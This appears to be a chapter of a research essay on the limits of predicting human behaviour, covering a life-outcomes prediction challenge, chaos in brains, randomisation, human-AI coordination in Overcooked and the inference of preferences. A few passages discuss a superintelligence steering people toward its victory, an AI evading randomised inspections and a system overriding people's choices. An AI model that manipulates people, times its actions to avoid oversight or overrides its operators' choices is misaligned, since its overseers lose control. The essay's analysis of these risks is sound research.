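In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (2020), Salganik, Lundberg and more than a hundred colleagues tried to measure how predictable people's lives are. They used a study that had followed thousands of children born in large American cities around 2000. Interviewers had questioned parents, teachers and the children, and visited their homes. The background data covered 4,242 families from the child's birth to age nine, with 12,942 variables for each family.

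The organisers chose six outcomes from the interviews at age 15: the child's school grades, the child's grit, eviction, material hardship, whether the main caregiver had lost a job, and whether the caregiver had taken part in job training. They gave competitors these outcomes for half of the families and kept back the rest for scoring. In the end, 160 teams submitted valid predictions, many of them using machine learning. The organisers scored each one as follows:

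R² = 1 − (squared error of the predictions) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

A perfect set of predictions scores 1, and one that does no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best submissions scored about 0.2 for material hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A benchmark model with only four variables did almost as well, and beat many of the teams. It used the mother's race or ethnicity, marital status and education when the child was born, and the same outcome, or a similar measure, at age nine.

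The teams used very different methods, yet their predictions were closer to one another than to the actual outcomes. They all did well on many of the same families and badly on a few of the same ones. Unusual cases were the hardest to predict, such as children with very high or very low grades and families who were evicted. A model that predicts panic can likewise miss rare reactions while scoring well on average.

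The agreement between teams suggests that the data lacked the necessary information, although the teams may also have shared a blind spot. An interview with a nine-year-old cannot record that her father's employer will close when she is 14. Salganik and colleagues caution that their results cover six outcomes, one set of variables and one group of people. The competition took place in 2017, and its data excluded genetic and geographic information to protect privacy. The results therefore show the limits of those data and methods, and a later system with access to a family's messages and bank account might do much better. Predicting which way someone will walk in the next minute is also a different task from predicting their life six years ahead.

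The same study had already supported more than 750 published articles. Researchers who had learned a great deal about how disadvantage affects children still couldn't say which of these families would be evicted. An AI that had read all the articles might not be able to either.

### Chaos in the brain

More data and better methods may not remove every error. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, question the assumption that a superintelligence's power would be practically unlimited. They wrote for AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. By superintelligence they mean a system with arbitrarily high cognitive ability that still has to obey the laws of physics. Their main argument is about chaos, in which small uncertainties about a system's present state grow exponentially:

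u(t) = u(0) × e^(t/T)

Here u(0) is the uncertainty at the start, u(t) is the uncertainty after time t, and T, the Lyapunov time, sets how fast the uncertainty grows. Heninger (2023) illustrates this with pinball. The uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits one of the round bumpers, so an uncertainty the size of an atom grows to the size of a bumper after 12 bounces. Measuring the ball's starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four bounces.

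The evidence that brains are chaotic is mixed. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) describes experiments in which single neurons and small networks fired chaotically. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic but settles into a regular rhythm when the animal detects a smell it has learned. Recordings from the whole human brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, when uncertainty about the brain's state doubles every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or noise.

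If ordinary decisions were as chaotic as a seizure, the uncertainty would double more than a hundred times in a minute, and no measurement could be precise enough to predict them that far ahead. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) argues that, wherever a brain is chaotic, even the most accurate copy that physics allows would stop matching the original within about a second. It uses this to dismiss one kind of story about superintelligence, in which an AI makes a remark that slightly changes its listener's tone of voice in the next conversation, setting off a long chain of events that ends in the AI's victory. The AI would need exact predictions at every step to plan this.

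People do some things that others can foresee long in advance, so *Chaos in Humans* calls it "clearly false" that chaos makes everything about a person unpredictable. Parts of the brain may not be chaotic at the relevant moment, and chaotic activity can have stable statistics. Nobody can forecast the weather on a particular day next July, but historical records give a good idea of how often it rains in July. Beyond about ten days, those records predict the weather better than a detailed simulation of the atmosphere does. AI Impacts suggests that rules of thumb about people might similarly predict behavior better than a simulation of every neuron. The best possible forecast of what an office worker will do might then be a probability, such as 70 percent, however intelligent the forecaster.

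The statistics can also shift, because a brain may switch unpredictably between states that each have their own pattern of behaviour. AI Impacts thinks this makes some human behaviour inherently unpredictable. It is unclear how much this matters for a choice between two doors, because most of the evidence comes from neurons and brain recordings. Someone who has used the far door every morning for six years will probably head for it regardless of what a few of their neurons do. Chaos seems more likely to matter for someone hesitating between the two.

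*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence*, a reply to this kind of argument, argues that if planning were impossible wherever chaos is common, humans couldn't plan either. On its account, showing that a superintelligence would have little advantage over people would require showing that humans have already found nearly all the regularities in the world. It adds that some chaotic systems are controllable, so an AI might steer a system it can't predict in detail. This is a strong objection to the claim that chaos would keep a superintelligence close to the human level, but it doesn't count against the narrower claim that some individual acts can't be reliably forecast.

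### Events without precedent

Nobody can test whether a system is calibrated for some of the reactions that matter most, because those reactions have never happened. For example, no one has observed how the public would respond to confirmed news that an AI had escaped human control and could not be stopped, so there are no frequencies to compare with a forecast. Two forecasters might both have perfect records on ordinary fires and still disagree about this case, with one giving mass flight a 10 percent chance and the other 60 percent.

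A predictor facing a new event would have to reason from past events that seem similar, and its answer would depend on which ones it chose. People might look for information and talk to their colleagues if they treated the news like a fire alarm, but rush to withdraw cash if they treated it like a rumour about a bank. Intelligence helps with this choice because a good predictor can break a new event into familiar parts. The September 11 attacks were new in many ways, but people in the towers still gathered their belongings and helped each other, as people had done in earlier disasters.

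Experiments show that a good model can fail on new cases. Fudenberg and Liang had a simple theory that predicted play in a set of games very well. They trained an algorithm to find new games in which people would depart from the theory, then paid people online to play them, and the players did depart from it. This gives some support to both sides of the question, because the theory's success on familiar games did not carry over to all the new ones, but the algorithm predicted where it would fail.

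A lookup table can't predict what people will do in a situation it doesn't contain. Fudenberg and colleagues suggested in 2019 that economic models might transfer to new settings better than machine-learning models that outperform them on familiar data, but left the question for future work. If they are right, the system that best predicts ordinary choices may not be the best at predicting behavior in an unprecedented crisis. Nobody can test this on an event that has never occurred, and once it occurs there will be only one case to learn from.

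### People who react or randomise

People can also make themselves harder to predict. In the game of matching pennies, two players each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails. The predictor wins if the coins match, and the other player wins if they differ. Suppose that the other player tosses her coin instead of choosing, and that the predictor plays heads with probability q. The predictor's chance of winning is

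q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0.5 = 0.5

The result is 50 percent for every value of q, so no amount of intelligence can improve it. Even a predictor that knows everything about the player's character and history, and forecasts heads with a perfectly calibrated 50 percent, will lose half the rounds. The predictor could do better if it could measure the toss before guessing, or if the player favoured heads 60 percent of the time.

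People are poor at being random without an aid such as a coin. In 1953 Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, described a machine that exploited this in a guessing game. Boing Boing's *Can you beat this mind reading machine invented in 1953* (2023) explains that the machine secretly guesses left or right before the player moves a lever. A correct guess scores a point for the machine, and a wrong one scores a point for the player. The machine tracked patterns, such as whether a player who had just won twice with the same move then kept to it or switched. If the player had done the same thing the last two times a situation came up, the machine guessed that they would do it again. Otherwise it guessed at random. It beat people because their attempts at randomness contained habits. Boing Boing links to a playable version and calls it "very difficult to beat".

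Fudenberg and colleagues measured how strong such habits are. They asked people online to write strings of eight imaginary coin flips and told them they would be paid only if a computer could not identify the strings as human. The final data had 21,975 strings from 471 people. A forecaster had to state the probability that the eighth flip would be heads, given the first seven. For a real coin, no forecast can have an expected squared error below 0.25. The lookup table reached 0.2441 on the human strings. A forecast based only on the number of heads so far captured 59 percent of the possible improvement, while the best psychological theory they tested captured only 14 percent.

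An error of 0.2441 is only slightly better than chance. Someone using the table would guess the next flip correctly at most about 58 percent of the time. That would hardly help a system predict a single decision, but over hundreds of rounds the system would steadily come out ahead. The figure may understate how predictable people are, because the researchers removed participants who repeated the same string too often. The table also pooled everyone together, whereas Shannon's machine learned each player's habits.

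People may also react to a forecast they have heard. Suppose the building's system announces what share of the staff it expects at the far door, and some people then avoid the crowd. If it announces a share of f, the share who go there is 0.9 − 0.5f. An announcement of 70 percent would be wrong, because only 55 percent would then go to the door, but an announcement of 60 percent would be correct. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a published election forecast can also be correct after voters react to it, provided that their reactions change smoothly with the forecast. No announced forecast can be correct for a single person who is determined to do the opposite of whatever the system announces, although the system could still predict her correctly if it didn't disclose the forecast.

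Competition has a similar effect. AI Impacts notes that if someone finds a pattern in a financial market, they will probably trade on it until it disappears. A rival in a crisis may feign irrationality so that others cannot reliably predict its actions.

These defences are of little use to a frightened person. She would need to know that something is predicting her, have a reason to resist and have a coin to hand, and people in a smoky office usually meet none of these conditions. People under stress also tend to fall back on habit, which may make some of them easier to predict. Deliberate randomness is more practical for people who can plan ahead. For example, a team overseeing an AI system could roll a die each hour to decide whether to inspect its work. Even if the system had correctly estimated the chance of an inspection at one in six, it could not predict which hours were safe without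 seeing the die.

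## Errors that come from treating people as ideal reasoners

All forecasters are equally unable to predict random choices, but one who assumes people will choose the best option also makes errors that others avoid. In the office fire, this forecaster estimates a 1 percent chance that any given employee will take the far door, but 70 percent of the staff take it. Whether the error does harm depends on how the forecaster uses the prediction, and in some games it does none.

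### Planning around a perfect partner

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) uses two small games to show that an AI can safely assume ideal reasoning from an opponent but not from a partner. In the first game, the AI moves and then an opponent replies, trying to keep the AI's score low. The AI goes right, where it expects 3 points against the best reply, but the opponent blunders and the AI gets 7. In the second game, the AI and a human partner share the score. The AI goes left because a correct reply there would earn 8 points, the best outcome. The partner blunders, and they get 1 point, the lowest score in the game.

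The researchers suggest that this is why programs trained only against other programs can beat human experts at competitive games such as Go. To test cooperation, they built a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. The players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and serve it in a dish for 20 points. One kind of AI agent learned by playing with copies of itself, and another by playing within a small population of AI agents. A third learned by playing with a model of human behaviour, a neural network that copied people's moves. The researchers trained this model on half of the roughly 16 games they had recorded between people in each kitchen.

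In simulation, the agents trained with copies of themselves did very well together but much worse with a simulated human player, a model trained on the other half of the recorded games. The researchers then had 60 people play in five kitchens, pairing each person with one kind of agent. Agents trained with the human model scored higher than the others in three kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Their overall advantage over both other kinds was statistically significant but smaller than in simulation, probably because people learned to work around an awkward partner. This analysis left out games in which people mostly watched the agent or got in its way. When those games were included, the advantage over agents trained with copies of themselves just missed significance (p = 0.06).

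Carroll and colleagues describe what seemed to go wrong for the agent trained with copies of itself. In a kitchen with two pots, it used only the top one, and stood waiting for its partner to serve soup from that pot while the partner was filling the other. In a ring-shaped kitchen, it acted as if everyone would walk round in the same direction, and kept bumping into people until they gave way.

These agents were trained as if a partner would be skilled and share their habits. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) relaxed both assumptions. They trained 32 agents separately, so that each developed its own habits, and saved a copy of each before training, halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent to play with all of these copies. In games with 114 people, it outscored agents trained with a model of human play, although it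 had trained without any human data. Practice with bad partners was essential. When the untrained and half-trained copies were left out of its training, the average number of soups delivered fell from 10.6 to 4.7 with a simulated human, and from 8.6 to 1.0 with an untrained partner.

All those practice partners had learned to score as many points as possible, but people may not want that. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a player who dislikes onions and makes tomato soup, even though it takes more steps. An agent trained by the 2021 method could cope with a clumsy partner, but it spoiled this player's soup because it couldn't cope with a partner who had a different goal.

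Later methods have outperformed the 2019 agents. In 2023, *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* reported an agent that scored higher on average with people in the ring-shaped kitchen than an expert human partner did. In *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to generate new practice partners. In games with 80 people in a harder kitchen, this method scored 88, compared with 64 for the best method using only simulated partners. Among the older methods, training with a model of human play worked best in that kitchen, contrary to the 2021 result.

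Varying the training environment is another remedy, besides modelling people. *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) went back to training a single agent by having it play with itself, but constantly varied the kitchen. This agent cooperated better with people than agents trained with a population of partners. Carroll and colleagues had suggested in 2019 that this might work. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, varied both the kitchens and the partners. Their agent scored higher than five earlier methods in games with 73 people, played in two kitchens it had never seen. It also predicted people's next moves better than chance, and more accurately for players who scored well. If this pattern holds outside the game, the people who most need help may be the hardest to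 predict.

These results come from one simple game, which *OvercookedV2* (2025) calls inadequate for testing coordination with unfamiliar partners. A player who makes a mistake loses a few points, so the game offers little evidence about frightened people. The results do show that an agent can play very well with agents like itself and still be a poor partner for a person, and that better training can fix much of this.

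### Reading a mistake as a preference

A system that watches people to learn what they want can make a worse error. Suppose the office's building system sees 70 percent of the staff take the far door and assumes that they are noisily rational, with a beta of 1. It can then work out how much they prefer that door:

U(far) − U(near) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) / β = 0.85

In fact, the near exit is better for them by 2 units. Choosing a different beta would not help, because the system would still infer a preference for the far door, of 0.42 at a beta of 2 and 1.69 at a beta of 0.5. Watching more fires would only make it more confident in that wrong inference.

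If the system then tries to help, it will send everyone to the far door. Without its directions, 100 workers would spend a total of 240 minutes in the smoke, with 70 taking three minutes each and the other 30 taking an average of one minute. Those directions would raise the total to 300 minutes, whereas sending everyone to the near exit would cut it to 100, as long as the workers didn't get in each other's way.

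The same behaviour could also occur if people prefer the near exit by 2 units but tend to choose the option they value less. With a beta of −0.42, 70 percent would still be expected to take the far door, so their choice of door doesn't show which explanation is right.

### The same behaviour fits many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this problem. They describe a person by a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner p, the procedure that turns those goals into behaviour. Together they produce the person's policy π, a complete list of what the person does in every situation:

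p(R) = π

In this setup, the observer knows the whole policy and can therefore predict every action perfectly. Its task is to infer the goals from that policy.

The first result is that any behaviour is consistent with any goals. An observer can pair any reward function with a planner that ignores it and produces the observed policy anyway. This makes helping risky, because whatever the helper does, some goals that fit the evidence would make its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

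The natural response is to apply Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. The table applies their argument to a worker who takes the far door. The first three explanations are theirs, and the fourth is one most people would find sensible.

| Planner | Goals | What this implies about the worker |
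|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour, whatever her goals | None | She is indifferent between living and dying |
| Always picks the action with the highest immediate reward | One point for whatever she actually does | She wanted to do exactly what she did |
| Always picks the action with the lowest immediate reward | Minus one point for whatever she actually does | She hated every step |
| Usually sensible, but drawn to familiar routes | Get out quickly | Habit led her the slow way |

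The first three explanations need only a description of her behaviour and a few extra lines of code. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because any explanation that fits her behaviour produces the same description when its planner is run on its goals. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest. Reversing both the planner and the goals in the sensible explanation gives another that is about as simple, in which she wants to stay in the smoke and is bad at getting what she wants.

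Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, but do not prove, that a sensible explanation of human behavior is more complex than the absurd ones. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a person's social security number, affect how much people will pay for goods, and the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full explanation would have to include the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are rational, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The proofs assume a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the sensible explanation was the shortest. Even if the conjecture about complexity is wrong, an explanation with the opposite goals is about as simple as the sensible one.

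The result implies that even perfect prediction of people's behaviour would not be enough for a system to help them. It could foresee every step the office workers take and still not know that they want to get out alive. This would hinder a hostile system less, because it can exploit an operator's behaviour without knowing what she wants.

### Ways round the problem

People infer each other's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what others want and what counts as reasonable, and that observation alone cannot supply these assumptions. A developer could give a system similar ones. For example, assuming that people in a burning building want to get out alive would rule out all the absurd explanations in the table. People can also state their goals, but speaking is behaviour too, so the system would also have to assume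 that they usually mean what they say.

An observer can also learn about someone's goals from how they made a decision. In an example from the same paper, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and think, based on the cards, that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and think from his confidence that he has the one hand that beats hers. Her call is the same in both cases, but her reasoning would reveal her goal. With a person, the observer would need to know how to read that reasoning in her brain.

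Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman (2016) built known biases into a model that infers people's preferences from their choices. In one of their examples, a man sets out for a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop and goes in, although another branch of the same chain was closer to where he started. An observer who assumes he is rational has trouble explaining why he didn't go to the closer branch. A model that allows for temptation can infer that he preferred the café but gave in when he got near the doughnuts. This works only for biases that researchers have already identified and put into the model.

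Rohin Shah and colleagues (2019) tried to learn the planner from data instead. They used simulated people with various biases and assumed either that the person was close to optimal or that their goals were known in some tasks. The learned planner could infer goals better than a planner with the wrong bias built in. But it was a neural network that only approximated planning, and the errors from this approximation outweighed the benefit. The researchers recommended combining data with what psychologists know about human biases.

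### How accurate the model has to be

No model of people will be exactly right, so it matters how much a small error distorts the inferred goals. Skalse and Abate's *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows which errors are harmless. The noisily rational model can have the wrong beta, or even the wrong kind of noise, and still identify the best course of action, as long as the person's most likely choice in each situation is the best one. In the office fire, the most likely choice is the worse door, so the model fails. Their *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) concludes that even very mild errors in the model can cause very large errors in the inferred goals.

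Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They also show that a small bias in the human model can cause an arbitrarily large error in the inferred goals, but only if the bias is chosen to do so. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error in the inferred goals is at most proportional to the error in the human model, so a better model of people guarantees a smaller maximum error. Their tests with simulated and human data support this.

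In the example of the two exits, a difference of less than one percentage point in people's choices can double the preference inferred from them. With a beta of 1, if 99 percent of people choose an exit, the inferred preference under the noisily rational model is 4.6 units. If 99.99 percent do, it is 9.2 units. The system would recommend the same exit in both cases, but it might decide differently about whether to keep that exit open if doing so meant a loss of 6 units.

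### Mistaking an accident for a plan

Idealising an organisation can be even more misleading, because an observer may treat thousands of people as a single mind. Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that governments tend to see an adversary's behaviour as more centralised, planned and coordinated than it is. Officials know about the delays, quarrels and misunderstandings in their own government, but mostly see only the results of their adversary's decisions. They look for a strategy that would explain those results, when the cause may be a local commander's initiative or a lost message.

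On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot. Soviet generals in Cuba had decided to fire when they couldn't reach their commander, without an order from Moscow. President Kennedy and his advisers discussed the attack as an escalation by the Soviet side. A letter from Nikita Khrushchev making tougher demands had arrived that morning, so it was easy to see both as part of a harder line from Moscow. Khrushchev misread the event too, and wrote to Fidel Castro the next day as though the Cubans had shot down the plane.

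Kennedy's advisers had agreed earlier that week that if a U-2 was shot down, the United States would attack the missile site responsible. When one was shot down, Kennedy chose to wait. He avoided an escalation without knowing who had given the order to fire, which is another case of someone acting well despite a poor understanding of what others were doing.

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10 percent chance that an adversary's leaders have decided to escalate, and a 50 percent chance that their forces will shoot down a plane if they have. If he wrongly assumes that the forces never act without orders, he becomes certain of escalation as soon as a plane is shot down. If he allows a 5 percent chance of an unauthorised attack when the leaders haven't decided to escalate, his estimate rises only to 53 percent.

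An AI could make the same mistake with its operators. If one engineer shuts it down for maintenance and another restarts it because nobody told her about the maintenance, an AI that models them as a single ideal reasoner might think the shutdown and restart were a deliberate test and try to work out its purpose.

### When idealisation works

Assuming rationality can also work well. In tennis, an ideal server should mix serves to the left and right so that both win equally often, because otherwise she could gain by using the better side more. Mark Walker and John Wooders (2001) found that the two win rates were about equal in professional matches. The players still fell short of the ideal, because they switched sides more often than they would have by choosing at random. They had also practised the choice thousands of times and seen the result each time, whereas few office workers have ever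 escaped from a fire.

A theory of ideal reasoners can also predict a group's behavior well when its members are far from ideal. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder (1993) simulated a market with traders that made random offers but could not trade at a loss. The traders achieved nearly all the possible gains from trade, as economic theory predicts for rational traders. Most of those gains came from the rules of the market. A correct forecast of a market is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster understands the people in it.

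Ideal behaviour can be a useful starting point for predicting people, even when it predicts them poorly on its own. *Optimal Behavior Prior* (2022) argues that people usually act more like experts than like someone moving at random. It trained models of players in the cooking game Overcooked to imitate optimal play first, then adjusted them using human-like data. These models needed less data and coped better with new kitchens, because they could use the data to learn how people differ from experts rather than how to play the game.

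Assuming too much irrationality is also a mistake. In the earlier example, an observer thought there was a 20 percent chance that a worker was sure the near exit was stuck, and raised his estimate to 66 percent when he saw her take the far door. If he had thought that everyone takes the far door 70 percent of the time out of habit, whatever they believe, his estimate would have stayed at 20 percent. He would have ignored a useful warning and might have sent other people to an exit that didn't open. Officials who expect panic likewise discount the good reasons people may have for what they do.

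Underestimating people can also seem to justify taking control of them. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if a system maximises what it believes are a person's goals, it gains by overriding her choices whenever she pursues those goals imperfectly. The more irrational the system thinks she is, the more it expects to gain. If it is wrong about her goals or her competence, it may override a choice that was right.

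Irrational behaviour can reveal more about a person's goals than perfect rationality would. An ideal reasoner always takes the near exit, whether it is better by 0.1 units or by 10, so her choice shows only which exit she prefers. A noisily rational person with a beta of 1 takes it about 52 percent of the time when it is better by 0.1 units and almost always when it is better by 10. An observer who sees enough of her choices can therefore tell how strongly she prefers it.

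Chan, Critch and Dragan tested this idea in *Human irrationality* with simulated people in three environments. In all three, for some kinds and degrees of irrationality, an observer with the correct model of an irrational person could infer her goals better than he could infer a rational person's. Short-sightedness, for example, could make her act differently depending on her goals where a rational person would act the same way whatever her goals. But the researchers gave the observer the correct model, which Armstrong and Mindermann show he could not have learned from behaviour alone. When he wrongly assumed that a systematically biased person was rational apart from random errors, he sometimes did worse than if he had ignored her behaviour.

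## How to model limited and stressed reasoning

An observer can learn a lot from people's mistakes if he has the correct model of how they make them, but nobody has such a model. The cognitive scientists Ho and Griffiths write that engineers come to them for the latest model of human behaviour, in a form that would fit into a control system, and leave disappointed. Engineers need a model that is accurate and also works in situations nobody has studied. Expected utility theory can be applied to any choice, but its predictions are often wrong. The biases that psychologists have documented since the 1970s describe behaviour well in particular situations, but it is hard to know which of them will prevail in a new one, such as a smoky office.

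### Noise, habit and ignorance

Noise alone can't explain the office fire. With any non-negative beta, the noisily rational model predicts that at least 50 percent of the staff will use the near exit, but only 30 percent did. Modellers usually represent haste or fear by lowering beta, so anyone who treats panic as extreme noise will predict that the crowd splits evenly between the exits.

A model with two mental states does better. Suppose that calm people take the near exit 88 percent of the time, as they would with a beta of 1, and that stressed people follow habit and take it only 10 percent of the time. If a share w of the staff is calm, then

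0.88 × w + 0.10 × (1 − w) = 0.30

and w is 0.20 / 0.78, or about 0.26. Roughly a quarter of the staff must have been calm.

The perfect fit is no evidence that the model is right, because w could have been set to match any share from 10 to 88 percent. The result could be explained equally well if nobody was stressed but many people didn't know that the near exit existed. If those who knew about it took it 88 percent of the time and the others never did, about 34 percent of the staff must have known.

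The two explanations come apart in other situations.

| Situation | Near exit, if stress and habit are the cause | Near exit, if ignorance is the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Another fire in the same conditions | 30% | 30% |
| A calm drill | 88% | 30% |
| A fire after everyone has seen the near exit | 30% | 88% |

A second fire like the first would not help distinguish the two explanations, however many people it involved, but a drill with ten people could nearly show which is right. If eight of them took the near exit, that result would be about 160 times as likely under the stress explanation as under the other, assuming they chose independently. If all ten followed whoever moved first, their choices would count as only one observation, and seeing them at the near exit would favour the stress explanation by only about 3 to 1.

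In Bayesian experimental design, researchers work out in advance which test should reduce their uncertainty most, then run that test. *Identifying Informative Environments for Cognition Parameter Inference via Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) applies this method to models of how people think.

Stress and ignorance may each explain part of the behavior. In the drill records imagined earlier, half the staff had once used the near exit, and 50 percent of them took it in the fire, compared with 10 percent of the rest. Stress alone predicts 30 percent in both groups, and ignorance alone predicts 88 percent among those who had used the exit. A combination fits if about half the staff were calm and only a fifth of those who missed the drill knew about the exit. Because this model has two adjustable numbers and matches only two observations, it also needs a further test before anyone should rely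 on it.

### Thinking a few steps ahead

So far, each worker's best exit hasn't depended on what the others do, but it will if a corridor can jam. Each worker then has to predict people who are also predicting her. The standard theory of how ideal reasoners handle this is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody could do better by changing only their own.

People's choices in a guessing game can be far from the Nash equilibrium. Everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the prize goes to whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average. The only Nash equilibrium is for everyone to pick 0, since at any higher average someone could improve their chances by picking a lower number.

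Level-k reasoning, in which a player thinks a fixed number of steps ahead about what others will do, gives a different answer. Level-0 players pick at random, so their average is 50. A level-1 player expects this and picks two-thirds of 50, or 33. A level-2 player expects everyone else to pick 33, and picks 22. In general,

guess at level k = 50 × (2/3)^k

which gives 15 at level 3 and 10 at level 4, and approaches 0 as k grows.

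Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, ran this version with 67 people in four groups, for a prize of about 13 dollars a round. In the first round, the average guess was 36.7 and nobody picked 0. Almost half the guesses were close to 33 or 22, and no more than a tenth of the players seemed to have reasoned three or more steps. Another tenth picked numbers above 67, which can never be two-thirds of the average. The best guess was about 25, so to do well, players had to judge accurately how far others would reason. A player who reasoned all the way to 0 would have been much further off than one who stopped at 22.

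Guesses fell in later rounds, and by the fourth the group averages were between 3 and 17, but the players were not reasoning more deeply. Nagel found that the most common guess was still about two steps below the previous round's average. People mostly adjusted in the direction that would have worked better in the previous round, which someone in her first fire cannot do because she has no earlier fire to learn from.

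Players might stop after two steps of reasoning because they can't go further or because they doubt that others will. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (Barak and Costa-Gomes, 2025) includes a two-player guessing game in which the lower guess always wins, so picking 0 is safe whatever the opponent does. Only 6 of 72 students, mostly from quantitative subjects, picked 0 both times they played such a game, so doubts about other people can't fully explain why players stop early.

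The number of steps a person reasons through also depends partly on whom she thinks she is facing, so a predictor can't treat it as a fixed trait. In a three-player game, the same students guessed 29 on average against other people and 23 against two language models, ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. Those who picked 0 against the models often said they expected the models to reason well, though both models had picked 50.

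Level-k models also depend heavily on what level-0 players do. Suppose level-0 workers in the office leave by the far door out of habit, and the corridor behind it can jam. Level-1 workers expect a jam there and take the near exit. Level-2 workers expect a crowd at the near exit and take the far door. A modeller who doesn't know how many workers are at each level could justify almost any forecast.

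Colin Camerer, Teck-Hua Ho and Juin-Kuan Chong (2004) addressed part of this problem with the cognitive hierarchy model. Its players don't assume that everyone else is exactly one step behind them. They expect a mixture of all the lower levels, in the right proportions. The share of players who think k steps is

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

where τ is the average number of steps. Camerer and his colleagues found that an average of about 1.5 fitted many games. With that value, 22 percent of players don't think ahead at all, 33 percent think one step and 25 percent think two. A two-step player then believes that 40 percent of the others are at level 0 and 60 percent at level 1. She expects an average of 40 and guesses 27. A three-step player guesses 24, and further steps lead towards 22 instead of 0. The predicted average for the whole group is 33.5, not far below the 36.7 that Nagel observed.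 In this model, a player who thinks very deeply comes close to the winning number, because she allows for everyone who doesn't.

Either model could represent stress as fewer steps of reasoning. Buckert, Oechssler and Schwieren cite earlier findings that acute stress seems to impair strategic thinking and learning from feedback. In one laboratory experiment, stressed players picked higher numbers in the guessing game, but the difference was significant only in the fourth round, after the researchers had excluded six people whose cortisol had not risen. Leder, Häusser and Mojzisch (2015), in *Exploring the underpinnings of impaired strategic decision-making under stress*, compared students waiting for an exam with students waiting for an ordinary lecture. Their result supported the earlier one, though the two groups may have differed in more than stress. A modeller can reasonably assume that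 frightened people think fewer steps ahead, but has little basis for saying how many fewer.

Limited reasoning can help prevent a crisis. In *Averting Economic Collapse and the Solipsism Bias* (Guarino, Huck and Jeitschko, 2005), participants made a series of risky investments that paid off better when others invested too. In theory, even investors who have had only good results should eventually stop because they realise that others with worse results will pull out, and investment can suddenly collapse. The participants mostly relied on their own experience, investing more readily after a success and less readily after a failure. An AI that expected them to reason like ideal investors would have predicted a collapse that their limited reasoning helped to prevent.

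### Expecting other people's mistakes

Players in the basic level-k model may reason through only a few steps, but they always choose the best action given their beliefs. In Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey's quantal response equilibrium (1995), players make random errors in choosing, know that everyone else does too, and correctly estimate how often those errors occur.

The office can serve as an example. Suppose the near exit is better by 2 units if nobody else uses it, and that queues reduce its advantage by 0.25 units for every tenth of the staff who go there. If a share q of the staff goes there, its advantage is 2 − 2.5q. In the Nash equilibrium, 80 percent use it, because at that point the exits are equally good and nobody gains by switching. In a quantal response equilibrium, the share has to satisfy

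q = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (2 − 2.5q)))

The share appears on both sides of the equation because each person's choice depends on what the others choose. A modeller can solve the equation by starting with a guess and repeating the calculation. With a beta of 1, a guess of 50 percent gives the near exit an advantage of 0.75, which would attract 68 percent of the staff. At 68 percent the advantage is only 0.30, which would attract 57 percent. With further repetition, the share settles at 61 percent.

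The prediction depends on how well a worker thinks her colleagues reason. If she were just as noisy but thought everyone else was an ideal reasoner, she would expect 80 percent to use the near exit, see no difference between the two exits and choose at random. But she expects some colleagues to go to the far exit by mistake, which would shorten the queue at the near exit, so she is more likely to go there.

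The model again represents time pressure as a lower beta, now for everyone at once. But no value of beta produces the 30 percent in the original example, because if only 30 percent used the near exit, its advantage would be 1.25 units and the model would predict that more than half the staff choose it. The model also assumes that people judge each other's errors correctly. Commuters who choose between the same two roads every morning might learn to do this, but people in their first fire have had no chance to learn.

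Some later models drop that assumption and let a player be wrong about how noisy others are. Georg Weizsäcker (2003) found that players in experimental games underestimated their opponents' rationality, whereas Liu and colleagues cite research in which people overestimate others' rationality. Because these findings differ, a modeller would have to measure the error in the setting being modelled.

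### Weighing losses and risks

In prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky published in 1979, the value of an option is

V = π(p₁)v(x₁) + π(p₂)v(x₂) + … + π(pₙ)v(xₙ)

The function v measures each outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point and gives losses more weight. The function π gives small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. By Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, a loss weighs about 2.25 times as much as an equal gain, and a 10 percent chance of a loss is weighted like a chance of about 17 percent.

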